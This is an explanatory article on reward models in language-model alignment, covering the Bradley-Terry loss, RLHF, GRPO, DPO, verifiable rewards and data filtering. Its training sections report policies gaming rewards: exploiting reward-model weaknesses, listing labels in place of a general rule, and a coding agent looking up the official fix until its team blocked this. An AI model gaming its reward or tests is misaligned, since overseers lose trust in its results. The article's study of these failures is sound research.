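# Reward models as a bottleneck in aligning language models: their uses in training, data building and evaluation, and how they are improved

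## What a reward model is and why it may be a bottleneck

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, usually an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use it mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After this stage it continues documents well but often answers questions poorly. Later in training, developers sample answers from it, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution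 over possible answers to a prompt.

The aim of alignment is to get the model to behave as the people using it intend. Training adjusts the policy to the reward model's score rather than directly to what those people intend, so the policy can learn the reward model's errors. This is the basic reason to suspect a bottleneck, though the word covers several different claims, and some could be true while others are false.

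### Why people compare answers and a model scores them

Some goals can be written as a formula, such as winning a chess game or writing code that passes its tests. It is harder to write one for answering a question well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems are competent and most readers will prefer one, but hardly any could write a rule that explains their choice and also ranks the next two poems correctly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty to the user, who has "only an implicit understanding of the task objective".

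Researchers have tried using formulas to score text. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) described ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality and found that people preferred summaries produced by optimising a model of human preferences to those produced by optimising ROUGE. Earlier attempts to train on word overlap had produced text that scored highly but did not read as fluent language, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts.

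People can recognise a good answer without a formula, and their judgments can be collected as scores or comparisons. Scoring answers out of five requires every labeller to mean the same thing by a four, on every topic and every day. A comparison requires only a choice between two answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons are now common practice. Some teams also ask how strongly a labeller prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert they usually reduce the reply to a plain choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. A plain choice also doesn't show whether either answer is correct,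 because the chosen answer is only better than the other and both may be wrong.

Labellers cannot sit inside the training loop because reinforcement learning needs far too many judgements. The agents in the 2017 experiments needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a contractor took three to five seconds to compare two clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, fitted a model to it and used the model to supply the remaining rewards. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

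### The standard architecture

The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state for each token of a text. In an ordinary language model, a large unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a layer that has a single output. In the notation of *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), this replaces a d × |V| matrix with a d × 1 matrix, where d is the length of the hidden state and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last layer shrinks from about 524 million weights to 4,096.

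The prompt and the answer go in together, and the new layer reads the hidden state at the last token, often a special marker for the end of the text. A language model of this kind works from left to right, so only the last position depends on everything before it. The single number that comes out is the reward. (Some newer reward models write out a judgement in words first.)

Only the small new layer starts from random values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, explains that a reward model has to understand language, so it makes sense to start from a network that already does. The reward model presumably also inherits the language model's gaps in knowledge.

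### The Bradley-Terry loss

The labels are choices and the output is a number, so training needs a link between the two. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A network's output can be negative, so one writes each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) leaves

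P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then looks for the weights that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a quantity to minimise, and for one preference pair the loss is

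loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller picks the other answer, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the unexpected label pushes the scores about four and a half times as hard. This is useful if the label is right, but if the labeller made a mistake, the mistake affects the model more than the correct label would have.

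The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, the gaps add up to 3.0 and A must beat C 95% of the time. Human choices may not follow this pattern, and Lambert lists preferences that don't form a consistent order among the places where theory and practice differ. The formula also makes the chance of a mistake approach zero as the gap grows, but real labellers sometimes press the wrong button even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a labeller responds at random.

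The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.5, which leaves the 82% and the loss unchanged. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without any effect. A score of 2.0 therefore has no absolute meaning, and an answer with that score on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with 0.5 on another.

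Statisticians deal with this by convention, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A single shift fixes the zero point for the whole dataset but leaves the separate constant for each prompt unchanged.

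Those per-prompt constants don't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, but they matter when someone pools answers from many prompts and keeps the top scorers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled human-rated answers and kept the top 30%, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but the mean helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six of the paper's main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned from preference pairs. Their constants evidently carried some information about quality, which is a little surprising because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train them to.

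### InstructGPT

The method that made reward models standard in language-model training dates from early 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) justified using human preferences on the grounds that the problems were "complex and subjective" and that simple automatic metrics could not fully capture them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method in three steps.

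1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers each, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The team trained the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring every answer and a penalty on drifting too far from the model of step 1.

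Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the comparison data contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data when the team shuffled all the pairs together. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch prevented this. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

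The method worked well for its time. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3.

The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and another group that had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers at a time. The models predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy.

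These figures leave open whether the InstructGPT reward model had reached the human limit. The best possible predictor always picks the answer that most labellers would choose. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 72.6% agreement between them means this predictor is also right 72.6% of the time. If the same share of labellers dissents on every pair, it is right about 84% of the time. The reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy or as much as eleven points below it. Which was true could not be determined from the training data, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor.

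### Three uses and three senses of "bottleneck"

Reward models now provide the signal for training a policy, help build its training data by ranking and filtering sampled answers, and evaluate the finished model's output, including by picking the best of several answers for the user. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in much the same way. These uses overlapped from the start, as Ouyang and colleagues also selected their step-1 model by its reward-model score. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take a text and output a measure of its quality. A team that relies on one reward model throughout has no independent check on it. A bias towards long answers, for example, would affect the data and the training, then inflate the evaluation scores.

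A reward model can be a bottleneck in the sense that the policy learns about human judgement through its scores. In the third step of InstructGPT's training, the 31,000 prompts carried no human labels, so whatever the policy learned about human judgement in that step came through the reward model. Faults can be passed on in the same way. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had led labellers to reward humility, that the reward model had learned to score hedging highly, and that the policy had learned to hedge as a result. Training can also bypass the reward model. Demonstrations train the policy directly, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and for some tasks a verifiable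 reward, such as a unit test, can replace the learned score.

"Bottleneck" can also make a stronger claim, that the accuracy of the reward model's score caps the quality of the result. InstructGPT shows that this cap can't be a simple arithmetical one, since its reward model mispredicted more than a quarter of choices, yet the resulting policy won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3. Scattered errors may largely cancel out over many prompts. Errors that all lean one way are more dangerous, because training can push the policy towards them, raising the score without improving the answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a recent tutorial, still counts such reward hacking as a significant problem. The useful way to test for a cap is to substitute a more accurate reward model, hold everything else fixed and see whether the policy improves.

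Finally, reward models may be improving more slowly than the models they score. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert still describes best practices for training them as not strongly established, and knows of no open model released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Gehrmann ran a small test on a reward-model benchmark of hard translation pairs. CometKiwi, a specialised metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. The test is stronger evidence that tools like CometKiwi are neglected than that reward models lag in general.

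A reward model that lagged behind the policy would not necessarily hold it back. Leike and colleagues based their case for reward modelling on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. On tasks where this holds, a weaker reward model can keep improving a stronger policy, but it has to keep up with the policy when checking an answer takes as much skill as writing it.

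## Training a language model on reward scores

A reward model's scores change the language model most directly when developers use them in training. Developers repeat a short loop, often thousands of times, and each pass adjusts the language model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### One reinforcement-learning step

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a loop with these parts:

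1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples answers to them.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
3. A frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, computes how probable the same answers were at the start. The program uses this to penalise drift.
4. The program turns the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer is than the policy's average answer.
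5. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Step 5 is a policy-gradient update. For an answer y to a prompt x, with advantage A, the change in the weights θ is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make this answer more likely. A sets the size of the move, and its sign decides between forwards and backwards.

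The reward model affects the update only through A. In the simpler algorithms, A is one number for the whole answer and applies to every token in it. If a solution has nine sound steps but scores badly because its conclusion is wrong, all ten parts become less likely. The sound steps regain probability only over many samples, because they also appear in answers that score well.

### The objective and the KL penalty

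The standard objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient β that the developer chooses. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It starts at zero and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

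*Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to them. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, whereas maximising reward alone could make the policy collapse to a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token of InstructGPT's answers to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

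The objective has an exact solution, which the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* sets out:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, then with β = 1 the optimal policy makes the first e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^15, or about 3.3 million.

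The same exponential applies to the reward model's errors. If the model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's weight grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores has no effect because Z(x) cancels it.

Training only approximates this solution, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x). Some recent teams have dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves it out so that the policy can move more freely, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. The first reason for the penalty is weaker for Olmo 3, because much of its reward comes from programmed checks, which work even on answers unlike any in a preference dataset. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also describes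 five training runs without the penalty.

### From scores to advantages: a GRPO example

Raw scores make poor weights for the update. If four answers to a prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3, every weight is positive, so the update would push up the probability of even the worst answer. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is also arbitrary. For both reasons, the program needs to subtract a baseline from each score.

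Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value model, a further large network that learns to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score instead:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

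For the scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2. The deviations are −1, 0, 0 and 1, their squares average 0.5, and the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the two middle answers have no effect. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update.

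Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. Scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 then produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3. Without the division, the lowest and highest advantages would be −0.1 and 0.1 in the first group, and −1 and 1 in the second. If the reward model can't reliably tell a 1.9 from a 2.1, the division lets its noise affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality would. *Olmo 3* omits the division because it inflates the advantages on questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong.

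When all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Olmo 3* discards such groups and samples more prompts to refill the batch. A reward model therefore has to rank the policy's answers correctly and also spread out their scores, a spread known as reward variance.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and avoids both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. The derivation takes the exact solution above and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

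r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy can now stand in for the reward function under which it would be optimal. The term with Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

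This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the score replaced by β log(π / π_ref), called the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward when the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 10. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −1.0. The gap between them is 1.5, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, so the loss is again 0.20. The loss depends only on this gap, so it would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20. DPO can therefore make a chosen answer less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

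DPO takes much less compute and memory than PPO because it needs no sampling during training and no value model or reward model in memory. *Direct Preference Optimization* found it at least as effective as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

The DPO loss still depends on which answer is labelled as chosen, and swapping the two labels reverses the direction of the gradient. As in reward-model training, a wrong label has the strongest effect when the policy had ranked the pair correctly. If labellers systematically prefer confident answers, a DPO policy learns to be confident, just as a policy trained on a reward model fitted to their choices would.

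Removing the reward model also has a drawback, because a fitted reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen, including ones the policy starts producing only partway through training. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists DPO's failure to adapt to the policy's changing behaviour as one of its weaknesses. A team that wants new pairs needs a way to label them, such as human labellers, a judge model, a reward model or, as in *Olmo 3*, a rule that prefers a strong model's answer to a weak model's. Using DPO instead of a fitted reward model does not make the preferences themselves more reliable.

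### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward without any preference data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy answers a maths problem, and a checker extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checker runs unit tests. *Olmo 3* adds functions that test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints in the prompt, and gives a reward only if it meets all of them. GRPO uses these rewards exactly as it uses a reward model's scores. Pan and colleagues conclude that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm.

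A verifiable reward can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. At least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, this share falls to between 35% and 58%. Correct answers are usually rejected because of their format, as when a checker expects "1/2" and gets "0.5". Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker that kept trying found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

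Even a check that makes no errors covers only the property it was written to test. Comparing final answers accepts a correct result reached by bad reasoning. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule, but only the labels the rule predicted were checked. The trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

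Developers block such shortcuts as they find them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes how its team stopped a coding agent from looking up the official fix. The team deleted all later changes from the agent's copy of the software and blocked commands that could download them again.

The errors need not hurt training much if they are random. When a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but still favours right answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, collapsed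 with only 30% reversed. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy learned this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

Across the studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude, whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Some qualities, such as the tact of a condolence letter, have no programmed check. For these, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move towards having another language model grade answers against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria.

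### What current training recipes use

Recent technical reports show how developers divide scoring between rules and reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses rules and test cases where it can and no longer uses the conventional single-number reward model for everything else. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, keeps a separate stage of RLHF with a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. The table sorts individual training stages by the source of their reward. A dash means the report describes no such stage.

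| Recipe and stage | Learned reward model | LLM judge | Rubric | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* Think: DPO | – | – | – | – |
| *Olmo 3* Think: reinforcement learning | – | Qwen3 32B, for chat | – | Answer checker, unit tests, constraint functions |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*: RLHF | Generative, comparing all pairs of answers to a prompt | – | – | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: general reinforcement learning | – | – | – | Verifiable rewards across many kinds of task |
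| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: chat specialist | Generative, built on Ultra itself | – | Optional written principles | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: software specialist | – | – | – | Hidden tests |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: instruction-following specialist | Some RLHF data | For some instructions | – | Programmed checks |
| *DeepSeek-V4*: specialists | Generative; the policy is its own judge | – | For hard-to-verify tasks | Rules and test cases |
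| *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: merging the specialists | – | – | – | – |

The last row shows a new kind of stage. Both teams trained more than ten specialist models and merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This stage uses no reward model, but reward models helped train the specialists, so a fault in the chat specialist's reward could still reach the final model.

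The single-number Bradley-Terry model, standard in 2022, doesn't appear in the table. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the move to generative reward models by citing several studies in which they generalised better and so lowered the risk of reward hacking. For maths and code, verifiers have largely replaced learned reward models, but chat training still uses learned reward models or prompted judges. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that in chat, larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Generative reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so the team built a larger one on Ultra itself. DeepSeek goes further by having the policy grade its own answers. The policy then can't become larger or more capable than its judge, but it presumably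 shares the judge's weaknesses.

Combining sources of reward also helps, because a policy can game one narrow check more easily than many different ones. *Olmo 3* found that training only on following precise instructions raised scores for that skill but lowered scores for general chat. Adding the other tasks, with an LLM judge for chat, kept both high. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them one after another.

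### Lambert's case that engineering is the harder problem

In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) says that reinforcement learning at the frontier is "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". If so, a better reward model would not be the first thing a leading laboratory needs.

The scale of the computing supports this view. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 used about 5% as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For Beam, an open model released in October 2026, Lambert puts the figure at more than 170%. Most of that time goes to producing answers. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a talk from November, he shows data from a Microsoft production run in which the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, with the reward coming only at the end.

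*Olmo 3* reports the same difficulty. The part of the system that updates the weights spent 75% of its time waiting for answers. Better engineering, including a way to update the policy without pausing the machines that sample from it, cut the training of the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to 6, with similar results. Training can also become unstable because sampling and training run on separate software, which can compute different probabilities for the same token. The team had to correct the loss for this mismatch.

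The best evidence for Lambert's view comes from the Olmo team's extended training run. The team first released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps without first improving the reward. The model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance was still improving when the team stopped for lack of computing power. However, IFBench suits this kind of training unusually well because it tests whether answers meet explicit constraints, which is close to what the reward measured during training.

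Extra training steps help less when the reward has a loophole. On the logic benchmark where models learned to list labels, the proxy reward and the true reward began to diverge around step 250, and faster hardware would only have brought the policy to that point sooner. Contrary to Lambert, Pan and colleagues argue that reward design fundamentally governs whether reinforcement learning works, but they base this on a survey of the literature, not a measurement.

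The disagreement is partly about scope. Lambert says in the lecture that the learning signal is important and comes mostly from data engineering, but he sets that aside to talk about systems. His claim is about where effort goes at laboratories that already have rewards worth optimising. The Nemotron team's trouble with its chat specialist suggests that such rewards are still hard to build for open-ended conversation.

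## Building and filtering training data with reward models

A reward model can also shape a policy before training starts. Developers use its scores to pick the answers the policy will imitate, to decide which answer in a preference pair counts as chosen, and to drop examples that look useless or harmful. A prompted LLM judge or a programmed check can also provide the scores. The next training step uses the finished dataset, which usually doesn't record how close the scores were.

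### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, developers sample several answers to each prompt from a starting model, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune the starting model on the best ones. The selected answers form an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. The model learns to imitate them but learns nothing from the discarded answers.

Meta used this method for its Llama models. For *Llama 2* (2023), the team sampled answers only from its largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring answers too. Any quirk in the reward model's scoring could therefore affect models of every size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of sampling, each with 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round.

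Developers continued to use rejection sampling after the move to verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) used it between two stages of reinforcement learning, as Lambert shows in his December lecture. According to the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025), such a stage often yields around 800,000 examples once developers mix in older data. Lambert's textbook notes that teams rarely document how they choose the prompts or the reward model, which makes it hard to tell which choices matter.

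### Turning scores into preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of answers, so it can also use the answers that rejection sampling throws away. The usual procedure samples several answers per prompt from the policy, scores them, and takes the highest-scoring as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent version. The team sampled four answers per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, grade most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.

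Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and the policy produces five answers. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would prefer answer A.

| Answer | Score | What preferring A to it teaches | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, two sentences | 2.0 | – | – |
| B: correct, but five sentences | 1.6 | Keep to the requested length | 60% |
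| C: correct, but vague | 0.9 | Be specific | 75% |
| D: fluent, but says the sky reflects the sea | −0.2 | Get the physics right | 90% |
| E: repeats one phrase until cut off | −3.3 | Don't repeat yourself | 99.5% |

The usual rule pairs A with E. The label preferring A is almost certainly right, but the policy learns little from the pair if it rarely makes E's mistake. Pairing A with D addresses a mistake the policy is more likely to make. The policy can learn a subtle distinction from pairing A with B, but if the reward model's probabilities are accurate, about 40% of such pairs are mislabeled. Standard DPO treats all these pairs alike, regardless of the gap in reward.

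*RS-DPO* (2024) instead keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the example yields five pairs, and E is the rejected answer in four of them. In one of those four, the chosen answer is D, so the policy learns to prefer D's false explanation to E's repetitive one.

When a task has a known answer, developers can build preference pairs without a reward model. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen succeeded. It sampled five responses per case and paired those that reached the audited verdict with those that didn't. The 880 training cases yielded 559 pairs.

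### Relabelling and filtering existing data

Relabelling keeps the prompts and answers of an existing dataset and replaces the labels. It needs no new sampling, and a team can repeat it whenever a better scorer becomes available. A related dataset, *UltraFeedback* (2023), helped make AI labels common. Its team had GPT-4 score four answers to each prompt. For ratings of separate aspects of quality, they showed it all four answers together so that it would apply a consistent standard. The open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 later used similar pipelines.

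Relabelling can correct a labeller's mistake, but it can't fix a pair in which both answers are bad. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found such pairs in a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic. In some, both answers gave harmful advice, and the labellers had no option to reject both. These pairs have to be filtered out or rewritten.

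Filtering uses a score for each item in a dataset to decide which items to keep. *Olmo 3* filtered prompts before the reinforcement learning of its 7-billion-parameter model. It sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the model got more than 62.5% right (at least six). A model trained with GRPO learns little from such prompts.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflicts between aspects of quality, which occur in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's examples. The team trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the preference pairs on which the models for the other aspects agreed most strongly with the label. Training on 30% of the data, selected this way, worked better than training on all of it.

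There are no ground-truth labels for which examples a reward-model filter should keep, so *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, scores each method by how well a policy performs after training on the cleaned data. If the evaluation shares the filter's biases, those biases can raise the filter's score.

### Which pairs help most

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the choice of rejected answer. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. From each set of 200 they took seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and nearest one and two standard deviations either side of it. For each model, they made a separate dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained a policy on it, which gave 84 policies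 in total. They compared the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a policy's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model.

The best rejected answer usually lay two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with an answer two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. The highest-against-lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. This fits the sky example, since such pairs are easy to tell apart for reasons that do little to improve the policy.

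The usual rule can work less well as developers sample more answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below, so larger samples bring in stranger failures. Xiao and colleagues instead take the highest answer of the full sample and the lowest of a random five. With 400 samples, their rule had a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual rule. However, an earlier team had reported 48.2% with the usual rule and five samples, so sampling 80 times as many answers raised the win rate by less than one percentage point.

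In preference pairs, the quality of the chosen answer may matter more than that of the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) rescored existing answers with a reward model, sorted them into five quality tiers and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an intermediate version of Tülu 3, on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst answer always rejected, raising the chosen answer from the low tier to the best lifted the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answer varied. In a further comparison with identical chosen answers, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

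That study used a reward model to define quality and an LLM judge to measure most of the benefit, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the two models share. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, the same improvement in the chosen answers raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

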